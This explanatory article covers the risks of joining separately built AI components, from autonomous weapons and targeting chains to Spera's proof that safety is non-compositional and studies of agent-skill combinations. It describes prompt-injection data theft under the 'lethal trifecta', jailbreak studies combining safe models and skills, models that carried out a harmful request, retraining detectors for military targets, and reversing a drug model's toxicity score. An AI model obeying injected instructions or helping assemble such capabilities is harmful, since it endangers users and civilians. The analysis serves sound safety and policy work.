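# Risks from combining separately developed AI systems into a single capability

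## What it means to combine separately built AI systems

Combining AI systems means joining models, programs or devices that different organisations built, usually for different purposes, so that together they do something none of them does alone. The practice is common, and examples include driverless cars and office assistants that read their users' email. It becomes a safety problem when the combined system can do serious harm that the makers of the parts did not intend and had no reason to check for.

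An early statement of the problem concerned autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates them. In *Robotics* (2015), a *Nature* comment in which four researchers set out their worries about intelligent machines, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the components of such weapons already existed and "just need to be combined". For example, he thought that self-driving car technology and the tactical control learned by a game-playing program could together support missions to hunt down targets in a city.

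Russell had made a similar case to diplomats that spring, at the Geneva meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Russell (2022) recalls that part of the job was to clear up confusion about the word "autonomy". Much of the early debate was about machines hitting civilians by accident. Russell came to see that emphasis as a strategic mistake and worried more about the use of such weapons in very large numbers.

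### What the two systems could do in 2015

The word "just" carries a good deal of Russell's argument, so it helps to be exact about what he proposed to join.

Google's project report for May 2015 listed 23 Lexus SUVs driving themselves on public streets, mainly in Mountain View, California, and nine prototypes on closed test tracks (Google, 2015). The cars had covered 1,011,338 miles in autonomous mode since 2009, with safety drivers aboard. One night, when a cyclist riding against traffic turned left toward one of the cars, the software predicted the rider's path, and the car stopped and gave way. Google listed 12 minor accidents in more than 1.8 million miles of autonomous and manual driving and blamed none of them on the self-driving car. Fortune (2016) thought "disengagements", the occasions when the driver had to take over, gave a clearer picture of how dependable the software was. California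 requires every company with a testing permit to report them each year.

So the driving half of the example was a supervised prototype that worked in a few places. The technology has since matured. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the driverless taxi service that Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened in Austin in March 2025. Driverless military vehicles now exist as well.

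The game-playing program was DQN, short for deep Q-network, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, had published it in *Nature* three months before Russell's comment. DQN received the pixels on the screen of an Atari console, the score, and the number of actions available, without being told what the actions did. By trial and error it learned to estimate, for each situation *s* and each action *a*, the quantity

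Q\*(s, a) = max over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s, a, π ]

Here the r terms are the points won at each step from now on, γ is a discount that makes later points count for less, and π is the policy, the rule for choosing actions after this one. Q\* is the best discounted future score the player can expect after doing *a* in *s*, so the player plays well by picking the action with the highest estimate. Using the same algorithm and settings for every game, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. It did badly on games that require long planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

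Another limit matters more here. The survey *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. A DQN trained on *Space Invaders* could not have driven a car. The method could be applied to a new task, but somebody would have to build a new training environment and a new score to maximise. Russell's example therefore works better as a claim about combining techniques than about combining finished products, and on that reading "just" understates the work involved.

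The developers of these techniques had uses far removed from weapons in mind. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement of DQN, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) hoped that this kind of technology would one day plan a backpacking trip through Europe and help researchers in climate science and medicine.

### Joining and repurposing

A *component* is an AI model, program or device, such as an object detector or a camera drone, that does one job and can go into a larger system. The *integrator* is the organisation that joins components into a working system. An *interface* is the agreed form in which one component passes data or commands to another. It lets two teams that have never met build components that fit together.

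*Repurposing* means using a component for a job its developer did not intend. *Dual-use* is an older and looser term. According to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful uses. Arms-control specialists now apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. Writers on technology and society apply it more broadly still, to anything with a good intended use and a harmful unintended one. Both of these current senses appear below.

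Joining and repurposing are easy to confuse because real cases usually involve both, but they differ in where the dangerous ability comes from. A soldier who uses a hobby drone's built-in tracking to follow a person has repurposed one component, which could already follow people when it left the factory. An integrator who connects driving software to a weapon and a target-recognition program, which finds and classifies military objects in sensor data, has joined components into a machine that can drive to a target and attack it, which no part could do alone. A developer who thinks hard about misuse has a fair chance of foreseeing what the soldier does, but would have to know what other people are building to foresee the integrator's machine.

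### The driving chain and the targeting chain

Much of this subject turns on the resemblance between two sequences of operations, one civilian and one military.

The civilian one is the *autonomy stack*, the chain of programs that lets a vehicle drive itself. In the classical version that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Localisation compares the data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their speed. Prediction forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, and planning picks a safe and comfortable path between them. Control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

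Each stage passes a defined output to the next, so the stages can be replaced. According to Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the documentation of an open-source stack, users can replace a module such as localisation by wrapping their own software to fit the project's interface. The vehicle can be replaced too. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* shows a single reference design for private cars, taxis, buses, shuttles, trucks and carts.

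The industry has been moving away from this layout. In 2024 Tesla replaced everything from camera input to the commands that move the car with a single neural network, and other manufacturers are following. Such a network has no boundary between perception and planning where an outsider could insert a part. Someone who obtains the complete network could still use it as one large component in their own system.

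The military sequence is the targeting process, which the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides into six steps for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something that may be a target (find). Staff confirm what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and sensors follow it (track). If the sensors lose it, staff go back a step or two. Staff then decide what effect they want and by what means, check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and an estimate of collateral damage, and obtain approval (target). An order goes to the operator of a weapon only after approval (engage). Afterwards, sensors observe the result, and commanders decide whether to strike again (assess).

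| Function | Autonomy stack | Targeting process |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data on the surroundings | Sensing | Find |
| Establish a position | Localisation (the vehicle's own) | Fix (the target's) |
| Detect and classify objects | Perception | Find and fix |
| Follow moving objects | Perception and prediction | Track |
| Choose a course of action | Planning | Target |
| Carry it out | Control | Engage |
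| Check the law of war and obtain approval | None | Target |
| Apply force | None | Engage |
| Judge the effect of the force | None | Assess |

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observes that autonomy in any physical machine comes from integrating the same three capabilities: sensing, deciding and acting. These capabilities can also be spread across a network of machines. SIPRI prefers to ask which functions run without a person, rather than whether a system "is autonomous", because autonomous navigation may not raise the serious legal or ethical difficulties that autonomous targeting does. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes the same distinction and calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions".

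Even the rows that match differ in content. A car has to identify a person and the direction the person is moving. The Air Force's staff need to know whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, then its platform type, then, if possible, its intent. A classifier can't learn any of this from driving data, so an integrator has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere or do without it.

Worryingly, an integrator could leave out the legal check and the approval. People do both in the Air Force's process, and SIPRI thought it debatable whether a computer could, or should, reason about principles such as proportionality at all. A weapon will still function without a legal check, whereas a vehicle that cannot locate itself will not reach its destination. Integrators therefore must get the shared functions right for the system to work, but they face no comparable engineering pressure over the functions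 that only targeting has.

Putting more of the chain on one platform also leaves people less time to intervene. The Air Force notes that when the aircraft that detects a target is armed, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and approval and the strike may follow without lengthy coordination.

Technology with both civilian and military uses also complicates diplomacy. SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation* reports that several delegations feared a new treaty protocol on autonomous weapons would hold back civilian innovation, because so much of the underlying technology could be dual-use.

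### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, classify the risks of civilian AI by how the harm arises. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would object to. Accidental risk covers unintended harm from the intended use, whether the technology fails or works as designed. Structural risk is the harm that the development and spread of AI can do to economies, societies and relations between states without any particular culprit or malfunction.

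Arming a commercial drone is an example of misuse in the physical world. Drones for farming and photography increasingly navigate by themselves and can identify and track people and objects, and armed forces and non-state groups have quickly adopted these features for combat. Someone who adds a weapon to such a drone creates a combination that the drone's manufacturer may openly oppose.

One accident they mention is a self-driving car crash that kills the passengers. A car with a modular stack is itself a combination of systems, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains how it can fail where the modules connect. A perception module may do well on detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. The car can therefore drive badly even when each module passes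 its own test.

In the structural case, if developers publish highly capable models for anyone to download, weaponising a commercial drone becomes easier for everyone at once, which changes what weaker states and armed groups can do. Boulanin and colleagues add that restricting access also carries a risk, since states that feel shut out may turn to other destabilising means.

The scheme is useful, but it fits single products better than combinations. Misuse depends on what "the creators" wanted, and a combination has several sets of creators who may want different things. An armed drone is misuse to the drone's maker but intended use to the army that assembled it. Experts also disagree about how much has changed. When the SIPRI team asked specialists about generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and physical attacks, three said that it introduced new threats, five that it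 mainly expanded existing ones, and three that it altered their typical character. The sample was small and the question was broader than combinations, but the answers are far from a consensus that the threats are wholly new.

### What the maker of one part can know and control

A developer can lack knowledge of the final system, control over it, or both. The maintainers of an open-source stack lack knowledge almost by design, because they publish an interface so that strangers can attach their own software without asking. Those strangers don't have to report what they attached or what vehicle the software now drives. DeepMind was in a similar position after it published its method.

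DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, by contrast knows how its products are used and has publicly opposed their use as weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point out that armies have still used them on a massive scale, above all in Ukraine. They compare DJI's position with Toyota's a decade earlier, when the terrorist organisation ISIS adopted the company's pick-up trucks. The comparison is a reason not to treat AI as a special case, and they accept that many technologies can be used for violence. But they think AI lowers the barrier to sophisticated attacks, allows greater scale, and perhaps creates some new ways of doing harm.

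Some developers do not look for dual-use risks in what they build. Small and medium-sized firms told the SIPRI researchers that these risks were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less equipped than the large AI companies to deal with them. More diligence would help, but even a careful developer cannot inspect a combined system that does not exist yet. Whether that system will be dangerous depends mostly on which other components the integrator adds, what goal it sets, and whether it requires a person to approve the final step. The integrator knows these things, but it may know much less about the parts it bought or downloaded, such as what data their developers trained them on and in what conditions they fail.

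## Why components that are harmless alone can be dangerous together

A developer who cannot foresee the finished system can still test the part, but a system built entirely from safe parts can be unsafe. Spera (2026) gives a short proof of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A property is compositional if checking the parts is enough to establish it for the whole. Spera writes about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, but the proof does not depend on that and applies equally to vehicles and weapons.

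### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera treats each capability as a point. A capability is anything a system can do, and it may come from an AI model, a piece of software or a person. Points are connected by rules of the form

{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ} → t

which means that anyone who has all of s₁ to sₖ also has t. Having all but one of them yields nothing.

The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. To compute it, start with A, apply every rule whose left-hand side is already complete, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears:

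C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {t : some rule S → t has S ⊆ Cᵢ}

A capability remains available after it is used, and every round before the last adds at least one more. Since there are finitely many capabilities, the process has to stop.

Spera's running example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities: understanding the request and knowing the customer's profile. In the first round it gains flight search, hotel search and visa checking. In the second it gains price comparison, which requires both searches and the profile. It adds bookings in the third round, and insurance, an itinerary and local recommendations in the fourth. Its twelfth capability, offering a discounted package, comes only in the fifth round because it requires the flight, hotel and insurance together.

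Given a list of forbidden capabilities, a set A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them. This definition covers both the capabilities already in A and those they can lead to.

### The three-point counterexample

Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule, {u₁, u₂} → f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₁.
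- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Two developers could each test their own component perfectly and correctly report that it cannot lead to f, yet anyone who obtained both would have f.

The failure comes entirely from the "and" in the rule. If every rule had just one capability on its left-hand side, any capability reachable from A and B combined could be traced back, one predecessor at a time, to a single starting capability. That starting capability belongs to A or to B, so that set could reach the same capability alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Testing the parts separately would then be enough, because if neither set could reach f alone, they couldn't reach it together.

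A *conjunctive dependency* is a capability that appears only when two or more other capabilities are present together. Checking components separately can miss a danger only if at least one step leading to that danger is a conjunctive dependency.

### Driving, target recognition and weapon release

The same reasoning applies to the kind of machine that worried Russell. Let d be driving, r be target recognition, w be remote weapon release, and f be a vehicle that drives to a target and attacks it without a person choosing the target. The rule is {d, r, w} → f.

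A vehicle with d and r can scout but has no weapon. A vehicle with d and w carries a weapon, but a person has to pick the target and fire. A weapon with r and w can recognise targets but cannot move around to look for them. By this definition of f every pair is safe, so an inspector who tested every pair as well as every single component would still pass them all.

Spera calls {d, r, w} a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning a set of components that together reach a forbidden capability but no longer do if any one is removed. When organisations pool their capabilities, the combination is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set.

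The result depends on which capabilities the list forbids. If regulators banned every weapon that chooses its own targets, including stationary ones, {r, w} would be unsafe on its own. The set {d, r, w} would then no longer be minimal, because it would remain unsafe without d, and restricting driving software would not prevent the forbidden capability.

Suppose, under the original definition, that three suppliers sell interchangeable products for each function. Any driving product will work with any recognition product and any release mechanism, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 minimal unsafe sets, and blocking f means breaking all of them. Removing one driving product breaks nine and leaves 18. Even removing two products from every function, six of the nine in total, leaves one of each, which is all an integrator needs, so blocking f requires removing all three products for at least one function.

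If only one company makes recognition software, there are 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 minimal unsafe sets. All nine contain that company's product, so removing it is enough to block f. In general, the number of minimal unsafe sets is the product of the three supplier counts, and the minimum number of removals needed to block f is the smallest of those counts. The logic of controlling a scarce component also underlies real export controls.

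"Removing" a supplier is hard, though, because a ban on new sales does not take back what customers already own. A ban has even less effect on an *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. The count also has to include every substitute that is good enough for the purpose, even if it is worse than the market leader.

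Checking whether a particular group is a minimal unsafe set is easy. An inspector computes the closure of the group, then computes it again with each member left out in turn. A group of k members needs only k + 1 closure computations, and Spera's algorithm does each in time proportional to the size of the rule book. Spera nevertheless classes this check as coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a fast method. That can't be right unless P = NP. The number of sets, however, can become unmanageable. With ten functions and three suppliers for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. An inspector can avoid most of that work by listing functions instead of products, provided the products are interchangeable.

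### How often this happens

The proof shows that the failure is possible. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Safe Skills Collide* that the proof doesn't predict how often the failure occurs.

Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, in which AI systems complete tasks that need several software tools. Conjunctive dependencies appeared in 42.6% of the records overall, with 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. The TaskBench records already had labels showing which steps depended on which. For ToolBench, Spera inferred the dependencies with an automatic rule, and two people checked a tenth of the records and largely agreed with each other.

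These figures describe ordinary tool use, and Spera does not claim that any of the tasks led to a safety incident. They are good evidence that "and" rules occur in practice, but they don't show what share of such rules leads to harm. The 42.6% figure is also tentative. Replication on two further collections was still pending when the paper appeared, and Spera's follow-up paper attributes the same figure to a telecoms deployment, which doesn't match the description above. Spera also works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method.

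Wang and colleagues looked for harmful combinations among 1,520 agent skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Agent skills are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. The researchers sorted what each skill could do into eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten combinations of these that a cautious administrator would forbid. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of the forbidden combinations. But when those 651 were paired with each other, 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs contained at least one.

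Most of the flagged cases were false alarms. The scanner matched words and code patterns, so it could count a skill as able to use the network just because the skill's documentation mentioned it. In a manual review of 200 flagged cases, about 18% held up after weighting for how common each type was. If a pair's several flags tend to be right or wrong together, roughly 4% of all pairs are risky, or about 8,600 pairs in one registry. The 4% is a rough estimate because only one person reviewed the cases, after seeing the verdicts of two AI models, but it is still far from zero. By construction, a scanner that looks at one skill at a time would have caught none of these pairs.

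The study covers only pairs, so a combination like {d, r, w} would have passed. The same 651 skills form about 45.8 million groups of three. Wang and colleagues' checker compares lists of capabilities, so it can test everything a user has installed against the ten forbidden combinations in less than a millisecond. Running tens of millions of groups to see what they actually do would take far longer.

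Two other studies tested combinations in practice. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that people could get harmful outputs from combinations of individually safe language models much more often than from any one of the models, sometimes ten times as often. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of unmodified agent skills, chosen from skills that generally passed security checks. With prompts that helped connect the skills, the pairs produced harmful behaviour in about 28% of trials on one model and 10% on another.

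Spera's model leaves out this work of connecting. In the model, f appears as soon as d, r and w are present, but in reality an integrator has to make them work together before they form a weapon. Adding integration skill as a fourth capability, i, fixes this by changing the rule to {d, r, w, i} → f. If few people have that skill, components that look dangerous in theory may stay harmless for years. Integration skill is also the capability most likely to become easier to obtain as AI models take over more programming.

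### Old mathematics

Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is not new mathematics. Logicians have long known that rules containing "and" behave this way, and security engineers have dealt for decades with attackers who combine two modest permissions into a powerful one. Wang and colleagues cite a 1988 result by McCullough on noninterference, the property that secret activity in a computer system has no effect on what outsiders can observe. Two systems that each have this property can lose it when they are connected. Researchers later looked for similar problems among phone apps, and one analysis covered 13 million pairs of Android apps.

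Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), proves that the model is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied for decades. On this account, any system with "and" rules can fail in the same way.

This doesn't weaken the argument, but it makes the problem less specific to AI than the paper's title suggests, and it gives engineers methods they can borrow. For example, when an integrator adds one tool to a large system, known Datalog techniques can update the safety analysis by recomputing only the conclusions that the tool affects.

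### Someone has to know the dangerous rules

A more serious limitation is that the closure includes only what follows from the listed rules. If nobody has written down {d, r, w} → f, the computation will classify {d, r, w} as safe, and that result will look proven. Spera leaves open how to learn the rules reliably. Records of past tasks can reveal combinations that people have already used, but they contain no examples of new dangers.

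The best-known practical rule of this kind comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in an email or web page. An agent with all three properties can therefore read a malicious email, follow its instructions and send the user's private files to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties prevents this attack, so the three form a minimal unsafe set.

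Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, before Willison stated the general rule. The companies usually fixed their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave, but Willison notes that they cannot protect users who mix tools from different sources. By combining the tools, these users become integrators, probably without knowing it.

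Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable defence, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

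Within days Willison found a mistake in Meta's diagram. It marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe, but a correction to the post *New prompt injection papers* (2025) explains that this pair can do harm even without access to private data, because an attacker can make an agent delete or alter something. In Spera's terms, Meta had listed a set of three as minimal when two of its members were already unsafe together. If a large company with a strong interest in the answer can get a three-item rule wrong, regulators should expect gaps in any list that covers vehicles, sensors and weapons.

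### Components that refuse

Spera claims that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design". This is true within Spera's model, where the rules are fixed and a rule always takes effect once its conditions are met. As the follow-up paper makes explicit, adding a capability can destroy safety but never restore it, so the model cannot represent an added safeguard.

Suppose g is a device that blocks the weapon until a person approves the target. Then {d, r, w} is unsafe while {d, r, w, g} is safe. The model does not allow this, because everything reachable from the smaller set must also be reachable from the larger one. Meta's rule includes such a guard when it permits all three properties under human supervision. Meta concedes that a user may approve a warning without reading it, so a guard can fail, but the model excludes even guards that work.

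A designer could also change the component itself, replacing w with w′, a release mechanism that accepts orders only from an authenticated human operator. If the mechanism works, there is no rule {d, r, w′} → f, and better component design has removed the danger. The theorem shows that testing components separately cannot certify the whole, but not that every version of a component is equally dangerous in combination. Spera's wording does not clearly separate these two claims.

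There is some evidence that, although an agent's skills determine what it is able to do, whether it tries depends largely on the model running it. Wang and colleagues gave three Anthropic models the same harmful request with the same pairs of skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued every command needed in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. In a separate test, six models from other companies agreed to the request more often with no skills installed (17 of 18 times) than with the risky pair (11 of 18).

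It is harder for a component to refuse a harmful use when its inputs don't show what system it is part of. A language model may receive the whole request, but driving software receives sensor data and a destination and returns steering commands, all of which may look much the same whether the vehicle carries parcels or a gun. An integrator with access to the code or the model's parameters may also be able to remove the refusal. And if two companies build release mechanisms that require a human operator and a third does not, the integrator will buy from the third.

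## How separately built systems are joined or put to a new use

In the rule {d, r, w, i} → f, i stands for the skill of making driving software (d), target recognition (r) and a weapon (w) work together. An integrator can do this by connecting programs through a shared interface, retraining a model on new data, having a general model assign tasks to the other systems, or replacing several components with one network. Sometimes an integrator can repurpose a program just by changing its goal, without joining it to another system.

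### Programs that exchange messages

The simplest arrangement is the classical autonomy stack, in which each program runs by itself and passes its results to other programs in an agreed format, such as a list of nearby objects with the category, position and speed of each. The integrator starts with working programs and a message specification, and writes an adapter for any program that does not follow the specification.

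A common standard saves the most work when there are many products on both sides. Connecting m aircraft to n autonomy programs separately takes up to m × n integrations, while connecting them through a shared standard takes only m + n. With ten aircraft and ten programs, the standard reduces the number of integrations from as many as 100 to 20.

US law requires major weapon programmes to use modular designs with standard interfaces as far as practicable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the idea to a wall socket that accepts any brand of appliance. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) explains that a weapon can have hundreds or thousands of interfaces, so programmes should standardise only the important ones, such as those next to parts likely to change.

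In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force bought Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, from General Atomics and Anduril, and awarded separate contracts for the "mission autonomy" software to a pool of six companies. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, every vendor must comply with a government-owned interface standard, so that any company's software can run on any of the aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base reported early flight tests that paired RTX Collins software with the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software with Anduril's. Later, Anduril's aircraft took off under Shield AI's program and switched to Anduril's own during the same flight (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Ukrainian makers of plug-in drone modules rely on the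 same principle at a far lower price.

The Air Force published the standard in July 2026. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* advertises as an advantage that programmers can update the mission software without affecting airworthiness, because the flight-safety systems are on the other side of the interface. This is sensible engineering, but airworthiness only concerns whether an aircraft is safe to fly. A new version of the mission software could change how the aircraft behaves in combat without changing its airworthiness, so somebody has to check the combat behaviour separately, and again for each new pairing of software and aircraft.

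The savings from open interfaces are plausible but largely unmeasured. Of the 20 programmes that GAO reviewed, 14 reported using open interfaces at least to some extent, while others cited added cost and design time as reasons not to. None of the 20 had formally compared costs with benefits. Retrofitting is especially expensive because the programme has to modify an existing design and buy the rights to its interface data. GAO also notes that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find weaknesses.

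Outputs in the same format can still differ in meaning. Suppose two detectors both report "vehicle, confidence 0.9", but one is right nine times in ten when it does so and the other only six. The planner receives identical messages, so it can't tell which is more reliable.

### Retraining on new data

A detector is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters, θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error on n labelled examples as small as possible:

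θ₁ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the correct answer (what is in the image and where), and ℓ measures how far the detector's answer is from yᵢ. To turn a car detector into a military vehicle detector, a developer replaces the examples with images of military vehicles and runs the training again, starting from θ₁ instead of random numbers. This usually takes much less data and computing than training from scratch, because the network's early layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which look much the same on cars and military vehicles.

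The retrained detector can keep the original's size, speed and message format, so an integrator can put it back into the same autonomy stack. The planner still needs instructions for handling the new categories.

Boulanin and colleagues observe that the computing resources needed to retrain or repurpose a model depend on its training data and on whether it is generative. For a small detector, labelled images are more likely to be scarce than computing power. An army with years of drone footage has plenty of them, while an armed group may have to rely on whatever is public.

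Retraining fails when the new examples do not resemble the images the detector will process in use. A car's camera records other vehicles from road height, usually on a road, while a drone's camera records them from above, and their crews may have parked them under trees and covered them with netting. Better training images can fix that problem, but they can't supply information that the drone's image does not contain. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so even perfect identification of a tank's type might not reveal which side it belongs to.

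A small civilian project suggests how little work it can take to join existing AI systems. *Now you see them, now you don't* (Atherton, 2019) describes how the software developer Chris Harris, who disliked cars in cities, erased them from video of a street to show what it would look like without them. In about a day, he joined two open-source programs, one that detects vehicles and one that fills in missing parts of images. Atherton, a journalist, speculated that a military display built on similar training data could pick out armoured cars or vehicles with unusual loads, since Harris's program struggled most with unusual-looking vehicles. Harris did not retrain a detector for military use, so his project is not evidence of how much work that would take.

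### A general model that gives the orders

A *coordinating model* is a general AI model, usually a language model, that turns an instruction into tasks for other systems. It receives the instruction, a list of the available machines and a description of the commands each one accepts. It then writes commands for the machines, and ordinary software checks that the commands are valid and sends them. The model can revise the plan as the machines report back. The defence company Scout AI has demonstrated such a system with a ground vehicle and drones.

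This approach appeals to integrators because nobody has to retrain the machines or make them communicate directly with one another. Adding another type of drone may require little more than a description of its commands, provided the drone can already fly and navigate by itself.

The Pentagon is funding this sort of coordination through its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme, which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, regardless of manufacturer. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the programme opened a competition for companies in January 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the results as of 19 November. The Pentagon's announcement describes the goal but not the method, so it is unclear how much of the work a language model would do.

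OpenAI has tried to limit its part in such systems. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies competing to build voice-controlled swarm software. Unnamed people familiar with the plan said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder noted that several defence officials also wanted generative AI only to translate, although the Pentagon had called in its January strategy for AI agents across the battlefield.

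The line between translating an order and deciding what to do is clear only when the order is precise. "Send two drones to the bridge" needs little interpretation, but "Find whoever is shooting at us and stop them" leaves much open, including how many drones to send and what counts as stopping someone. A model that turns the second order into commands has to settle these questions or ask the commander. If it settles them itself, it could shape an attack without any formal authority over targets. Even if OpenAI's model only translates, the integrator can connect its output to somebody else's targeting software.

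Communications are the other weak point. The drone news site DroneDJ (2026) points out that heavy electronic interference and limited bandwidth on battlefields mean each drone in a swarm needs substantial onboard processing power and has to operate semi-independently. A coordinating model on a distant server can set a task but can't steer every drone from moment to moment. If the connection fails, the drone's own software has to decide whether to continue, wait or return.

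### Replacing several parts with one network

A single model can also take over the work of separately trained components. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call a set of distinct components that includes at least one AI model a *compound AI system*. In *system-to-model innovation*, developers use what they learned from such a system to train or design one model that does the job without the other components.

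A simple example is a car with several sensors. A developer could train separate networks for the cameras, the radar and the lidar, and write a program that combines their predictions. Alternatively, the developer could train one network on all the sensor data. For detecting objects, either design can directly replace the other.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched through possible continuations using a policy network to propose moves and a separate value network to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, so what it learned for one could help with the other. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo, which had trained for months, by 100 games to 0.

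Merging the networks does not account for all of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo, because DeepMind changed the training method at the same time. AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero had fewer components than AlphaGo, but it still combined a network with a separate search procedure.

Training a single system to do a whole task requires data on that task from the first input to the final output. Car companies can collect this by recording what the cameras saw and what the driver did. Hardly anyone has comparable recordings of a vehicle driving through a city, identifying a military target and attacking it. Developers who join components can instead train the driving software on driving data and the recognition software on labelled images, without any examples of the two tasks together. This gives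 them a strong reason to keep the parts separate when the combination is unusual.

Schiestle and Imbrie think that training everything together may be more efficient, but that a compound system is easier to extend. A single network is also harder to inspect. If a car that runs on separate programs brakes for no reason, an engineer can check whether the perception program reported an obstacle that wasn't there. A single network may not produce a report like this for the engineer to check.

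Outsiders also cannot always tell which design a product uses. When OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Schiestle and Imbrie explain that the answer depends on whether the developer trained the "experts" and the part that chooses between them together or separately. If a regulation applied to combinations but not to single models, whether it covered a product would therefore depend on a training detail that only the developer knows.

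A combination can spread quickly once developers build it into a model. Users of language models had found that they got better answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI trained this behaviour into its o1 model, released in September 2024, so users no longer had to know to ask for it. By the end of November, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had also announced reasoning models, and anyone could download Alibaba's.

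Safeguards can move into a model in the same way. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first steered language models with separately learned adjustments, applied while the model ran. They later used the same idea in training to produce "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. An integrator can leave out an external safeguard, but has to retrain or otherwise alter the model to remove a circuit breaker.

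### Reversing an objective

In 2021 a Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, to speak about how someone might misuse its technology. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the company's researchers as saying that "the thought had never previously struck us". The researchers then decided to try misusing the technology themselves.

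The company had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them. It normally deducted points for predicted toxicity. The researchers reversed this part of the score, so that predicted toxicity earned points. In less than six hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

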